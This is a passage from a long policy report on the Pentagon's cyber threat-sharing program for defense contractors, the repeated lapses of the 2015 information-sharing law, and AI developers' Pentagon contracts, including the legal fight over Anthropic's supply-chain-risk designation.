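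One commenter suggested attaching an "impact statement" to information sent to uncleared firms, explaining what the information meant and why the Pentagon had sent it. The Pentagon cited its privacy and classification guides and did not adopt the idea, although companies without analysts most need such explanations. Another commenter objected that the rule left out companies that provide operationally critical support but hold no covered defense information. A shipping line might therefore have to report attacks to the Pentagon but be unable to join the program. The Pentagon said it would refer such companies to other agencies.

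The rule was also meant to make mandatory reporting cheaper. Contractors had needed a digital certificate costing about $175 a year, but the Pentagon said they could instead use the online account they already use to request payment. In 2026, DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* page still listed the certificate as a requirement for reporting an incident, so companies may not have saved anything.

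### What the Pentagon expected

The Pentagon estimated that up to 80,000 contractors had contracts that required them to report incidents. About 12,000 contractors already had clearances, so the rule made roughly 68,000 more eligible. The true number may be lower, because the reporting clause can appear in contracts with companies that never receive protected information.

The Pentagon expected 8,000 of the 80,000 companies, or 10 percent, to join within nine years. It based this forecast on cleared contractors, about 8 percent of which had joined. But cleared contractors are used to working with government security officials, and many have security staff. A machine shop without a clearance is probably less likely to apply. The forecast also required about 800 new members a year, three times the number of applications in 2022.

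| Expense | Pentagon estimate |
|---|---|
| Applying, or updating contact details | $36.31 each time, for 20 minutes' work |
| Voluntary reports | $1,089.20 a year per company, for five reports |
| Quarterly meetings | $3,485.44 a year for a company that attends all four |
| Government analysis of reports from 8,000 members | $4.1 million a year |
| Government system for receiving reports | $5.1 million a year |

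These estimates are more precise than the assumptions behind them. Contractors sent fewer than 700 voluntary reports a year between 2015 and 2021, far below five per member. The estimated government costs also cover only part of DCISE's work. Host reports that one contract, worth up to $563 million over five years, supplies much of the labor for DC3 as a whole. The rule includes no estimate of how many break-ins the larger program would prevent.

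### Membership from 2008 to 2026

The Pentagon does not publish a yearly membership series, but these figures from officials and the press show the trend:

| Date | Member companies | Companies eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 16 | Not known |
| April 2009 | 30 | Not known |
| September 2016 | 176 | About 8,500 |
| 2020 | About 700 | Not known |
| May 2023 | About 1,000 | About 12,000 |
| March 2024 | About 1,000 | About 12,000 |
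| Mid-2025 | More than 1,000 | Up to 80,000 |
| May 2026 | About 1,300 | Up to 80,000 |

The number of eligible companies for 2016 is an estimate from 2015. The rule also shows that the figure of 2,650 contractors Nextgov reported in 2014 was the Pentagon's estimate of how many companies were eligible in 2012, not how many had joined.

The date of the thousandth member is less certain. *DCISE Reaches 1K Voluntary Partners for Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program* (Edwards, 2024), dated June 2024, reports the milestone. But an HSToday article about GAO's 2022 audit mentioned it as the previous week's news, which suggests an earlier date. Edwards also repeats DC3's statement that membership had grown by an average of 24 percent a year. At that rate, 16 companies in 2008 would have become only about 500 by 2024, so DC3 must have calculated the average differently.

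Growth after the rule fell far short of the forecast. The Pentagon expected 2,580 members by the end of the second year, in April 2026. A month later the program had about half that many, having gained roughly 300 companies instead of 1,600. The program still grew somewhat faster than it had between 2020 and 2023, when it added about 100 members a year, but the number of eligible companies had risen more than sixfold.

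A halt in admissions contributed to the shortfall of 1,300 members, though a short pause could hardly account for all of it. Host describes a "brief pause" that had ended by May 2026, but gives neither dates nor a reason, and DC3 did not explain it in its notice inviting new members. The closure of DIBNet, the website through which companies applied, may have caused the pause, but this is only a guess. DC3 shut the site down on June 6, 2025, a day after announcing the decision, to cut costs, according to Hive Systems' *The Death of DIBNet* (2025). Companies now apply by email.

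### Four participation rates

| Comparison group | Size | 1,300 members as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor facilities | 12,500 | 10.4 percent |
| Contractors eligible under the 2024 rule | Up to 80,000 | 1.6 percent |
| Defense industrial base, NSA estimate | 100,000 | 1.3 percent |
| Defense industrial base, GAO estimate | 200,000 | 0.7 percent |

The first rate is a rough estimate of the share of cleared contractors, the group the program originally served, that have joined. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) gives the number of cleared facilities, and one company may have several, so the share of cleared companies could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of the 1,300 members may have no clearance. The 2023 comparison is cleaner because every member was then a cleared contractor, and about 8 percent of cleared contractors belonged.

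The second rate is the best measure of the 2024 rule's success. It should rise if suppliers like the hydraulics company are joining, but it is only 1.6 percent, so few appear to have joined. The rule also made the program look worse, because it immediately cut the participation rate from 8 percent to just over 1 percent even though no company left.

The last two rates show how much of the industry gets the warnings directly, but they are a harsh measure of the program because many companies in the industrial base sell the military ordinary goods and hold nothing the program was designed to protect.

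The program may reach somewhat beyond its members. DC3's *Framework Agreement (FA) Amendments* (2024) lists four optional additions to the membership contract, covering subsidiaries, overseas business units, outside service providers and supply chains. Under the first, a member can share unclassified government information with a wholly owned subsidiary that meets the program's conditions. A security firm that serves fifty small contractors could also be valuable if each contractor joins the program and authorizes the firm to see the warnings.

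### Whether the most important companies have joined

How many of the Pentagon's secrets a program with 1,300 members can protect depends on which companies belong. RAND estimates that only 266 companies have more than $100 million in annual revenue, so all of them could be members alongside more than 1,000 smaller firms. The program probably covers prime contractors well, since the largest ones helped start it and Edwards writes that it has attracted a considerable number of major contractors.

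Its coverage of important suppliers is much harder to judge. *DoD Cyber Crime Center*, a 2026 slide presentation by Kalka, lists makers of critical parts and sole-source providers among the members but gives no numbers. A sole-source provider is the only company that makes a particular item. If hackers encrypt the files of the sole maker of a munitions fuse, for example, production may stop even though every prime contractor is secure.

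To count how many critical companies are members, the Pentagon would have to list those that hold the designs or make irreplaceable parts for its most important weapons. It may not be able to do this yet, because it said in the 2024 rule that it was still working on ways to find out which contractors managed covered defense information. Until it knows, recruiting fifty critical companies may matter more than recruiting a thousand others.

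### What DCISE produced in 2025

DCISE issued 1,296 threat reporting products containing 170,503 indicators in 2025, according to DC3's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). That is about 467 indicators a day. The products range from urgent tips to long reports on a single hacking group, and include a weekly list of indicators for companies to load into their filters.

Kalka gives different totals for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025: 1,260 products and about 131,000 indicators. If DCISE counted the fiscal and calendar years the same way, the last three months of 2025 brought about 39,500 more indicators than the same months of 2024, but only 36 more products. DCISE may have received a few very long lists of indicators in late 2025.

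DCISE's analysts also held 26 meetings and outreach sessions with individual partners, where a company can ask why a hacking group wants its work and how the group behaves once inside a network. These 26 sessions would reach at most 2 percent of members in a year. Other members have some contact with the analysts through DCISE's larger technical exchanges, regional meetings and practice exercises.

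Much of the delivery was still manual. Kalka's slides list encrypted email as a main way of sharing information, and telephone calls for emergencies. In 2025, DCISE began developing an automated platform that would send indicators directly to members' systems.

### Services that do more than warn

DCISE now offers free services that resemble the NSA's. The most developed is DCISE³. A company sends its firewall logs, the records of connections between its network and the internet, to a service provider. The provider uses public and government information to score the threat from the other end of each connection, and can automatically block connections with high scores. Kalka reports that the service covers more than 350 firewalls and blocks 46,000 threats a month, or about four a day for each firewall. Many of these may be harmless routine scans.

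A newer service, ENSITE, puts a sensor on the company's network. The sensor looks for unusual patterns in encrypted traffic as well as known indicators, so it might catch hackers whose domains nobody has listed yet. DC3 also offers a 299-question review of a company's security. DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* describes another service that imitates an attacker and may include deceptive emails and attempts to break in.

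In the vulnerability disclosure program, a company lists its internet-connected systems, and vetted outside researchers search them for flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw, the program confirms it and tells the company, which makes the repair. Companies can take part without joining the DIB Cybersecurity Program. This may be why Nextgov/FCW counted about 1,500 companies using DC3's voluntary services in March 2024, when the DIB Cybersecurity Program had only about 1,000 members.

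The pilot began in April 2021 with 14 companies and 141 systems, and grew to 41 companies and 348 systems within a year, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Industrial Base Cyber Vulnerability Pilot Program Saw Participation, DoD Says*. DC3 and the agency that oversees cleared contractors made the program permanent in 2024. DC3 promotes it with the slogan "Support, NOT tattle", presumably because companies fear that the Pentagon will use the findings against them.

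According to Kalka, researchers submitted 231 vulnerabilities in 2025, and companies fixed 128. DC3's annual report appears to give 128 as the number of reports companies could act on and 39 as the number of flaws they had fixed. The two sources may use different definitions or dates, but the difference is large for such a small program.

In the slides, Kalka also credits the program with saving about $1.3 billion. This is 128 multiplied by $10.22 million, an estimate of the average cost of a data breach. The calculation assumes that every repaired flaw would have led to a breach, and that a breach at a small supplier costs as much as one at a large company. Most flaws never lead to a breach. If one repair in 100 prevented an average breach, the saving would be about $13 million, or about $4 million with 39 repairs. Even the smaller amount might justify the program, but nobody knows whether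 one in 100 is the right proportion.

### The evidence on effectiveness

DCISE's reports, indicators and blocks show that its staff are doing a lot of work. The repairs, whether 128 or 39, are better evidence that the program makes companies safer. But DC3's annual report and Kalka's slides don't give the number of break-ins at member companies, either before or after they joined.

Some evidence suggests that contractors like the program. Applications increased for years, and the Pentagon said that companies, universities and trade associations overwhelmingly wanted it to work with more contractors. Kalka told Host that anonymous sharing had built trust with members. However, membership is a weaker sign of satisfaction than at ND-ISAC, because the Pentagon's program is free and a company that stops reading its warnings has little reason to resign.

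The public evidence that DCISE has prevented harm is mostly Kalka's statement to Host that its tools had detected and stopped malicious activity on members' networks. This is believable, but Kalka did not say how often it had happened or whether the companies' other defenses would have caught the same activity. They might have, even if 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is unique, as claimed.

Outside reviewers have mostly examined how officials run the exchange. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's protection of contractors in August 2012 but restricted the report's distribution. GAO's 2026 certification audit cites the report's title, which includes the words "Management Improvements Needed".

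In *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements* (2018), the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed DC3, the NSA and two other organizations. All four had taken substantial steps, but none had met every requirement of the 2015 Act, according to MeriTalk's *DoD IG Chides Agency on CISA Cyber Threat Sharing Steps*. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspector general blamed the lack of a department-wide policy. Such a policy might speed up warnings, but an agency can follow every procedure and still share information that stops no attacks.

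GAO's 2022 audit is the closest look at the program's daily work, but it did not measure break-ins. The Carnegie Mellon study of the 2011 trial is still the most relevant evidence because it addressed what companies would have caught anyway. However, it covered a different service and mostly large contractors.

The program probably prevents some break-ins, given the number of indicators and repairs. It costs members little, so a contractor with someone to handle the warnings has good reason to join. But the evidence does not show whether the program prevents five serious thefts a year or five hundred, which matters when the Pentagon decides whether to spend more on warnings or on suppliers' basic security.

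### Why members look safer or less safe than they are

Comparing break-ins at member and non-member companies could give a badly wrong estimate of the program's effect, in either direction. Members may have had better security before they joined, which would make the program look more effective than it is. They may also do more valuable work and attract more skilled hackers, which would make it look ineffective.

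Counts of reported break-ins can also mislead, because members have better tools for finding intruders. Suppose 1,000 non-members suffer 100 break-ins in a year and discover 30, while 1,000 similar members suffer 70 and discover 42. If both groups report every break-in they discover to the Pentagon, the program would seem to have increased break-ins by 40 percent when it had reduced them by 30 percent.

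The program can also affect companies outside it. If a member reports a domain and a commercial vendor later lists it, non-members benefit too, and the difference between members and non-members shrinks. If hackers who fail at a member company attack a non-member instead, the difference grows, but the country as a whole is no safer.

### A study that could answer the question

The Pentagon could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which companies join first:

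1. It would recruit 4,000 eligible companies that had never been members and were willing to take part.
2. Investigators would check each company for existing intruders and record its size, type of work and security score.
3. A lottery would admit half the companies immediately, with help setting up the free services. The other half would join a year later.
4. At the end of the year, investigators who did not know which companies had joined would search all 4,000 networks with the same tools.

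The lottery would make the two groups similar on average, and the final search would find break-ins that the companies had missed. The comparison should count every company the lottery admitted, including those that ignored the warnings, because some real members ignore them too. DCISE should still phone any waiting company it knows is under attack by hackers. These calls would slightly reduce the measured benefit, but withholding such a warning would be indefensible.

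With 4,000 companies, the study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the break-in rate from about 10 percent in the waiting group to 7.5 percent among members. If only 2 percent of companies normally suffered a break-in, detecting the same proportional reduction would take more than 20,000 companies. At $10,000 a company, the final search of 4,000 companies' networks alone would cost $40 million, over four times what the Pentagon expected to spend each year on receiving and analyzing reports from 8,000 members.

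A cheaper study could use the firewalls that DCISE³ already monitors. When a routine indicator would normally take a few days to check, DCISE could send it to a random half of the firewalls immediately and to the other half after the check. It would then count the companies in the second group whose computers connected to a malicious site during the delay. Each connection would be one that the company's existing defenses had missed and an earlier warning could have blocked. Within months, the results would show how much the program's indicators add to members' existing defenses, though not how many thefts the program prevents.

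## The law that protects sharing keeps expiring, 2025 and 2026

Pentagon rules and signed agreements govern what contractors send to DCISE. When Lockheed Martin warns Boeing through ND-ISAC, or a machine shop sends a malicious domain to Homeland Security, the main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. Since that term ended in September 2025, Congress has renewed it for a few months at a time and let it lapse twice.

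### What a company may share

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting malicious software. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify, among other things, an attacker's scouting of a network or a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a flaw. Beyond lists of domains, an account of how hackers log in at night with stolen passwords should also qualify, so the Act protects some of the context that analysts value most.

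The law's definition of a threat in the U.S. Code (2020) excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only break a consumer service's terms of use.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, manually or with software, any personal information that it knows the indicator contains and that is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* also lets a company monitor its own network for security purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and another company's network with that company's written consent. This wording would have removed much of the carriers' concern about wiretap law in the 2011 trial.

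### The protections and their limits

The main protections are in two other parts of the Act, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* and the sharing rules in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024).

| Worry | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss suits over monitoring or sharing that follows the Act | Electronic sharing with the government must generally go through Homeland Security |
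| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other handle attacks | Prices, customer lists and competitive plans are not covered |
| Public-records requests | Federal and state agencies must withhold the information | Applies only to information shared under the Act |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | They may use it to help write cybersecurity rules |
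| Legal privilege | Giving information to the government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection | The information must already be privileged or secret |

The limit on lawsuits matters most to defense contractors. The Act makes Homeland Security's system the government's entry point for indicators that companies send by email, web form or automatic feed. The president may add a second entry point at another agency, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA. A contractor that emails a new domain to DCISE therefore probably gets no protection from lawsuits under the Act, but it would if it emailed the domain to CISA. For the same reason, the Act probably does little for the forty-person hydraulics company when it files a mandatory report with DC3. Privacy was a primary concern when Congress debated the Act, which may be why Congress kept the Pentagon and the NSA out of this role.

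Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Companies also have no duty to act on the indicators they receive, and the Act gives agencies no power to make sharing a condition of a contract. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's plan for mandatory sharing would have needed a separate law.

### What a lawyer would allow

Suppose the landing-gear company receives the hackers' invitation to rotor-bids.example. One of its engineers replied to the email, mentioning that she would be away for surgery. The company's analyst drafts a warning for ND-ISAC and CISA, and asks the company's lawyer to approve it. A cautious lawyer might decide as follows:

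| Item in the draft | With the Act | During a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The domain and the email's subject line | Send | Send, since neither reveals anything private |
| The full exchange of emails | Send the hackers' words; delete the engineer's name and her surgery | Hold until someone has checked privacy and wiretap law |
| How the hackers got past the login system | Send to both | Send to ND-ISAC under its non-disclosure agreement; give CISA a shorter version |
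| The price in the company's real bid | Delete | Delete |

The lawyer can approve sharing the domain even during a lapse because companies did not need the Act to do so. The large contractors in DSIE had been warning each other since 2007, eight years before Congress passed the Act. A lapse mostly adds work for lawyers, which delays sharing. If the lawyer takes from Wednesday to Friday to clear the emails, engineers at other companies may have typed in their passwords by then. A company with no staff lawyer may decide to send nothing.

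### Two lapses and three renewals

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it to December 11, 2026 |

The first gap lasted six weeks and the second a few days, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively to the period since September 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helps a company sued over something it shared in October 2025, but the company's lawyer could not have known in October that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

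Each renewal was part of a spending bill, so the Act's survival has depended on disputes over unrelated issues. The House passed the bill containing the September extension by 370 votes to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). The Act now expires on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

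On December 8, three days before that deadline, the House released another stopgap bill. It would extend the Act to March 19, 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). *House Releases Government Funding Bill Through March 19* (Williams, 2026) reports that House leaders planned a vote for the next day, but that the Senate also had to pass the same text and its spending talks had stalled over military funding and the war with Iran. Without a deal by midnight on Friday, December 11, the Act would lapse for a third time.

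### Who wants ten years and who objects

Almost everyone involved says they want a long renewal. In 2025 the White House asked for a ten-year renewal (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need legal certainty. The House had already included a ten-year extension in its version of the bill, which passed 216 to 212 (The Record, *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*). The Senate's version left the extension out.

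The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if Congress also adopted his free speech amendment, which would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people post (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He objects to the Biden administration's efforts to influence how those companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, took part in those efforts, but the administration denied that the agency's work had limited free speech.

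Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, both of which are called CISA. The agency does run the system that receives indicators, but a social media post about an election is not an indicator, and the Act already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat. Renewing the Act would give officials no new power over such posts. Paul's amendment may be worth debating for its own sake, but he seems to be using the Act mainly as leverage to get the amendment passed.

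That leverage will probably shrink in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to lead the committee, and she co-sponsored one of Peters's bills for a ten-year extension.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, favors a shorter renewal. He told Roll Call that Congress should renew the Act for a medium term and use the time to update it for AI. Daniel thought the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted them to mention distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) confirms that the Act does not specifically address AI. However, Congress has not updated the Act in more than a year of short renewals.

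### Whether the lapses reduced sharing

The Congressional Research Service warned that if the Act expired, companies might share less with the government and each other, and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. The Record wrote that the 2025 lapse had left federal officials "in the dark" about the full scope of threats to critical infrastructure, but it gave no figures.

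People who run sharing groups noticed much less change. Daniel had not seen "too much change" a year after the first expiry. The Health-ISAC, the exchange for hospitals and other health companies, said its members' sharing had barely changed. Both groups have reason to reassure their members, but they would also benefit from a long renewal and could have used a drop in sharing to argue for one.

However, their evidence comes from members of established exchanges, which have already signed agreements and settled what their lawyers will allow. Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Such companies don't show up in any group's records, and they probably include many small suppliers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) similarly argues that a company can't easily design a long-term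 sharing program around a law that may expire in a few months.

The first lapse would be hard to study even with good data, because it coincided with a government shutdown. If an agency passed on fewer indicators that October, the cause might have been a lack of staff. Daniel also said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the year, which he attributed to budget and staff cuts.

It is also unclear how much sharing the Act produced. GAO has said that policies and actions under the Act "positively contributed" to sharing, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before its too late*. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies. But the FBI official the firm quotes thanked the companies for inviting the bureau's technicians in, and did not mention the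 Act in that sentence. Homeland Security's free indicator feed also lost most of its participants after 2020, while the Act was in force. Legal protection may be necessary for some companies, but it wasn't enough to keep most participants in the feed.

### What contractors could still share

Most of the Pentagon's exchange would survive a lapse, even a permanent one, because it depends on other laws and contracts.

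| Sharing | During a lapse |
|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports to DC3 | Continue; the reporting clause and its separate laws still apply |
| Voluntary exchange with DCISE | Continues under the Framework Agreement, but loses the Act's guaranteed exemption from public-records requests |
| NSA services | Continue under each company's agreement with the NSA |
| Warnings within ND-ISAC | Can continue under the non-disclosure agreement, without the antitrust exemption or the protection from lawsuits |
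| Homeland Security's feed | Can continue technically, without the Act's protections |
| A direct warning from one company to another | Legal in many cases, but with no special protection |

During a lapse, contractors therefore lose the most legal protection when they share with each other. An antitrust case over Boeing warning Lockheed Martin about a domain is hard to imagine, but the companies' lawyers may be uneasy about competitors' analysts holding long private conversations without an antitrust exemption. A non-disclosure agreement can't stop a regulator or a customer from suing, because it binds only the companies that sign it.

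The small supplier is again in a weaker position than Lockheed, which has lawyers who can write a sharing policy for each possible expiry date. The hydraulics company may have no agreement with anyone except its customer, so without the Act it would have little legal protection if it warned a nearby machine shop.

### Meeting in confidence

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework that let industry councils, including the one for defense contractors, meet their government counterparts in private. Federal law generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and release their records, and the department had exempted that framework from the requirement. A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in 2026, but critics still see a gap in the legal protection for companies that take part.

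A ten-year renewal of the sharing Act would not close such a gap, because many of these discussions involve neither indicators nor defensive measures. If hackers shut down the only maker of a munitions fuse, for example, officials and contractors would need to discuss who else could make it, how soon and at what price. The Act's antitrust exemption expressly excludes prices and future competitive plans, so the contractors would need other legal protection before they could talk freely.

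## AI companies become defense contractors in 2025 and 2026

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements made these AI developers direct Pentagon contractors, who could potentially join threat-sharing programs designed for weapons makers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of only answering questions (CDAO, 2025).

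The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each of three companies, or 1 percent of each award's ceiling, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The notice lists one of them as AIQ Phase LLC, presumably xAI under another name. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier on similar terms, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists an extension of OpenAI's agreement to June 2027 but gives its potential value as only $1,999,999.

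In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed an agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", worth up to $3.5 million (HigherGov, 2025). OpenAI later won a contract to supply models for classified operations, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

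### Contracts outside the usual rules

All four 2025 awards were "other transactions". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible but legally binding agreements that pay for research and prototypes without all the rules for ordinary contracts. They suit technology companies without the large compliance departments of traditional contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

Other transactions are also harder for outsiders to examine. Poulson, who writes about military technology, points out that they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's spending site. The Pentagon's notices give each company's name, the ceiling, the first sum committed and the expected end date. They omit the agreement itself, its security terms and whether the company joined a threat-sharing program.

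The clause that gives contractors 72 hours to report a break-in is part of the standard procurement rules, so it doesn't automatically apply to other transactions. But a separate Department of Defense rule requires the same reporting duty in every type of agreement, expressly including other transactions, if protected defense information will be on the company's own unclassified systems. An agreement with OpenAI should therefore contain the duty if the company's engineers keep controlled Pentagon documents on a company server, but doesn't have to if they handle such documents only on the Pentagon's computers.

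The agreement still has to include the reporting duty. If its wording differs from the rule, the agreement prevails as long as the law allows its terms. The rule seems to carry over only the reporting duty, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate separately for the security measures in the ordinary clause.

### Which companies would qualify

The NSA's free services are easier to qualify for, since an active Pentagon contract is enough. All four companies probably qualified in July 2025, if the NSA counts an other transaction agreement as a contract.

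Whether these companies qualify for the DIB Cybersecurity Program is less clear. The program's rule defines a contractor as anyone who accepts any type of agreement to supply the Pentagon, and Host reports that "non-traditional acquisition entities" may join. But a member must also own or operate an unclassified system that handles covered defense information, and an AI company may not have one.

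Anthropic's experience shows that a company could supply important military software without holding any of the information that membership requires. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the government authorized its model, Claude, for work with controlled unclassified information. But Anthropic only provided the model for Pentagon deployments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon or another contractor received the model, and Anthropic could not see what military users typed into it.

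Google is more likely to qualify because it runs its own cloud, where government customers can store their data. Whether OpenAI and xAI qualify depends on what Pentagon information they keep on their own systems, which is not public.

Corporate structure may also keep warnings from reaching the companies that train the models. The Pentagon made two of its agreements with Google Public Sector LLC and OpenAI Public Sector LLC, not with their parent companies, which do the training. The program's optional amendment for subsidiaries lets a contractor share warnings with a company it wholly owns, but these two would need to share them with their parents. A cautious lawyer would want the Pentagon's written permission first.

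### Whether protection would reach the models

An AI developer's most valuable property is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers create the weights on training clusters, which are large groups of linked computers, and most of this work is unrelated to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's program was designed to protect information like the hydraulics company's drawings of military fittings, and commercial model weights don't fit its definition of "covered defense information" well. To qualify, material must come from the Pentagon or be something the company develops or uses to carry out its agreement, and laws or government-wide policies must restrict its handling or release. A model trained for the public probably doesn't qualify. The weights of Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security customers, are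 more likely to qualify because the rule's definition of technical information includes software.

This table applies the rule to four systems, assuming that the company is a member:

| System | Must the company report a break-in? | May it use Pentagon warnings there? |
|---|---|---|
| Company server holding controlled Pentagon documents | Yes | Yes |
| Training cluster for commercial models | Probably not | Only with written permission |
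| Company server holding a government-only model | Possibly | Possibly |
| Model on a classified Pentagon network | Not under this rule, which covers contractors' unclassified systems | Not under this rule |

Suppose DCISE learns that foreign hackers plan to exploit a flaw in the software that manages training clusters, and warns OpenAI. The company could use the warning to protect its server of Pentagon documents, but it would need the government's written permission to use it to protect the cluster that the hackers want. The rule has exceptions for foreign employees and overseas systems, but they don't mention American systems that hold no defense information. The limit to US citizens is also awkward for a company that employs many foreign researchers.

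If the hackers then copied the weights of a commercial model, OpenAI would probably have no duty under this rule to tell the Pentagon. It could still report the theft voluntarily.

The NSA's services would probably reach further, because its website filter and scans can cover systems that hold no Pentagon information.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Less than eight months after the July 2025 announcement, the Pentagon declared one of the four companies a risk to national security. The California court's order gives the most detailed account of how this happened.

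The Pentagon had been using Claude under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

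On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon also canceled the 2025 agreement.

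The ban was narrower than announced. In court, government lawyers backed away from Hegseth's statement, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Boeing, for example, could use Claude in its airliner business but not in Pentagon work on the systems the designation covered.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

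The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo that contained its whole rationale, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

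The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, in an opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions.

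The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no hidden access, reasoning that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each version's behavior in training. This is equally true of every other AI developer. The California court noted that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and that the government had not explained in the record why such tests would be inadequate.

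Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings apply different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The California court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

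On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

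### Eighteen days in June

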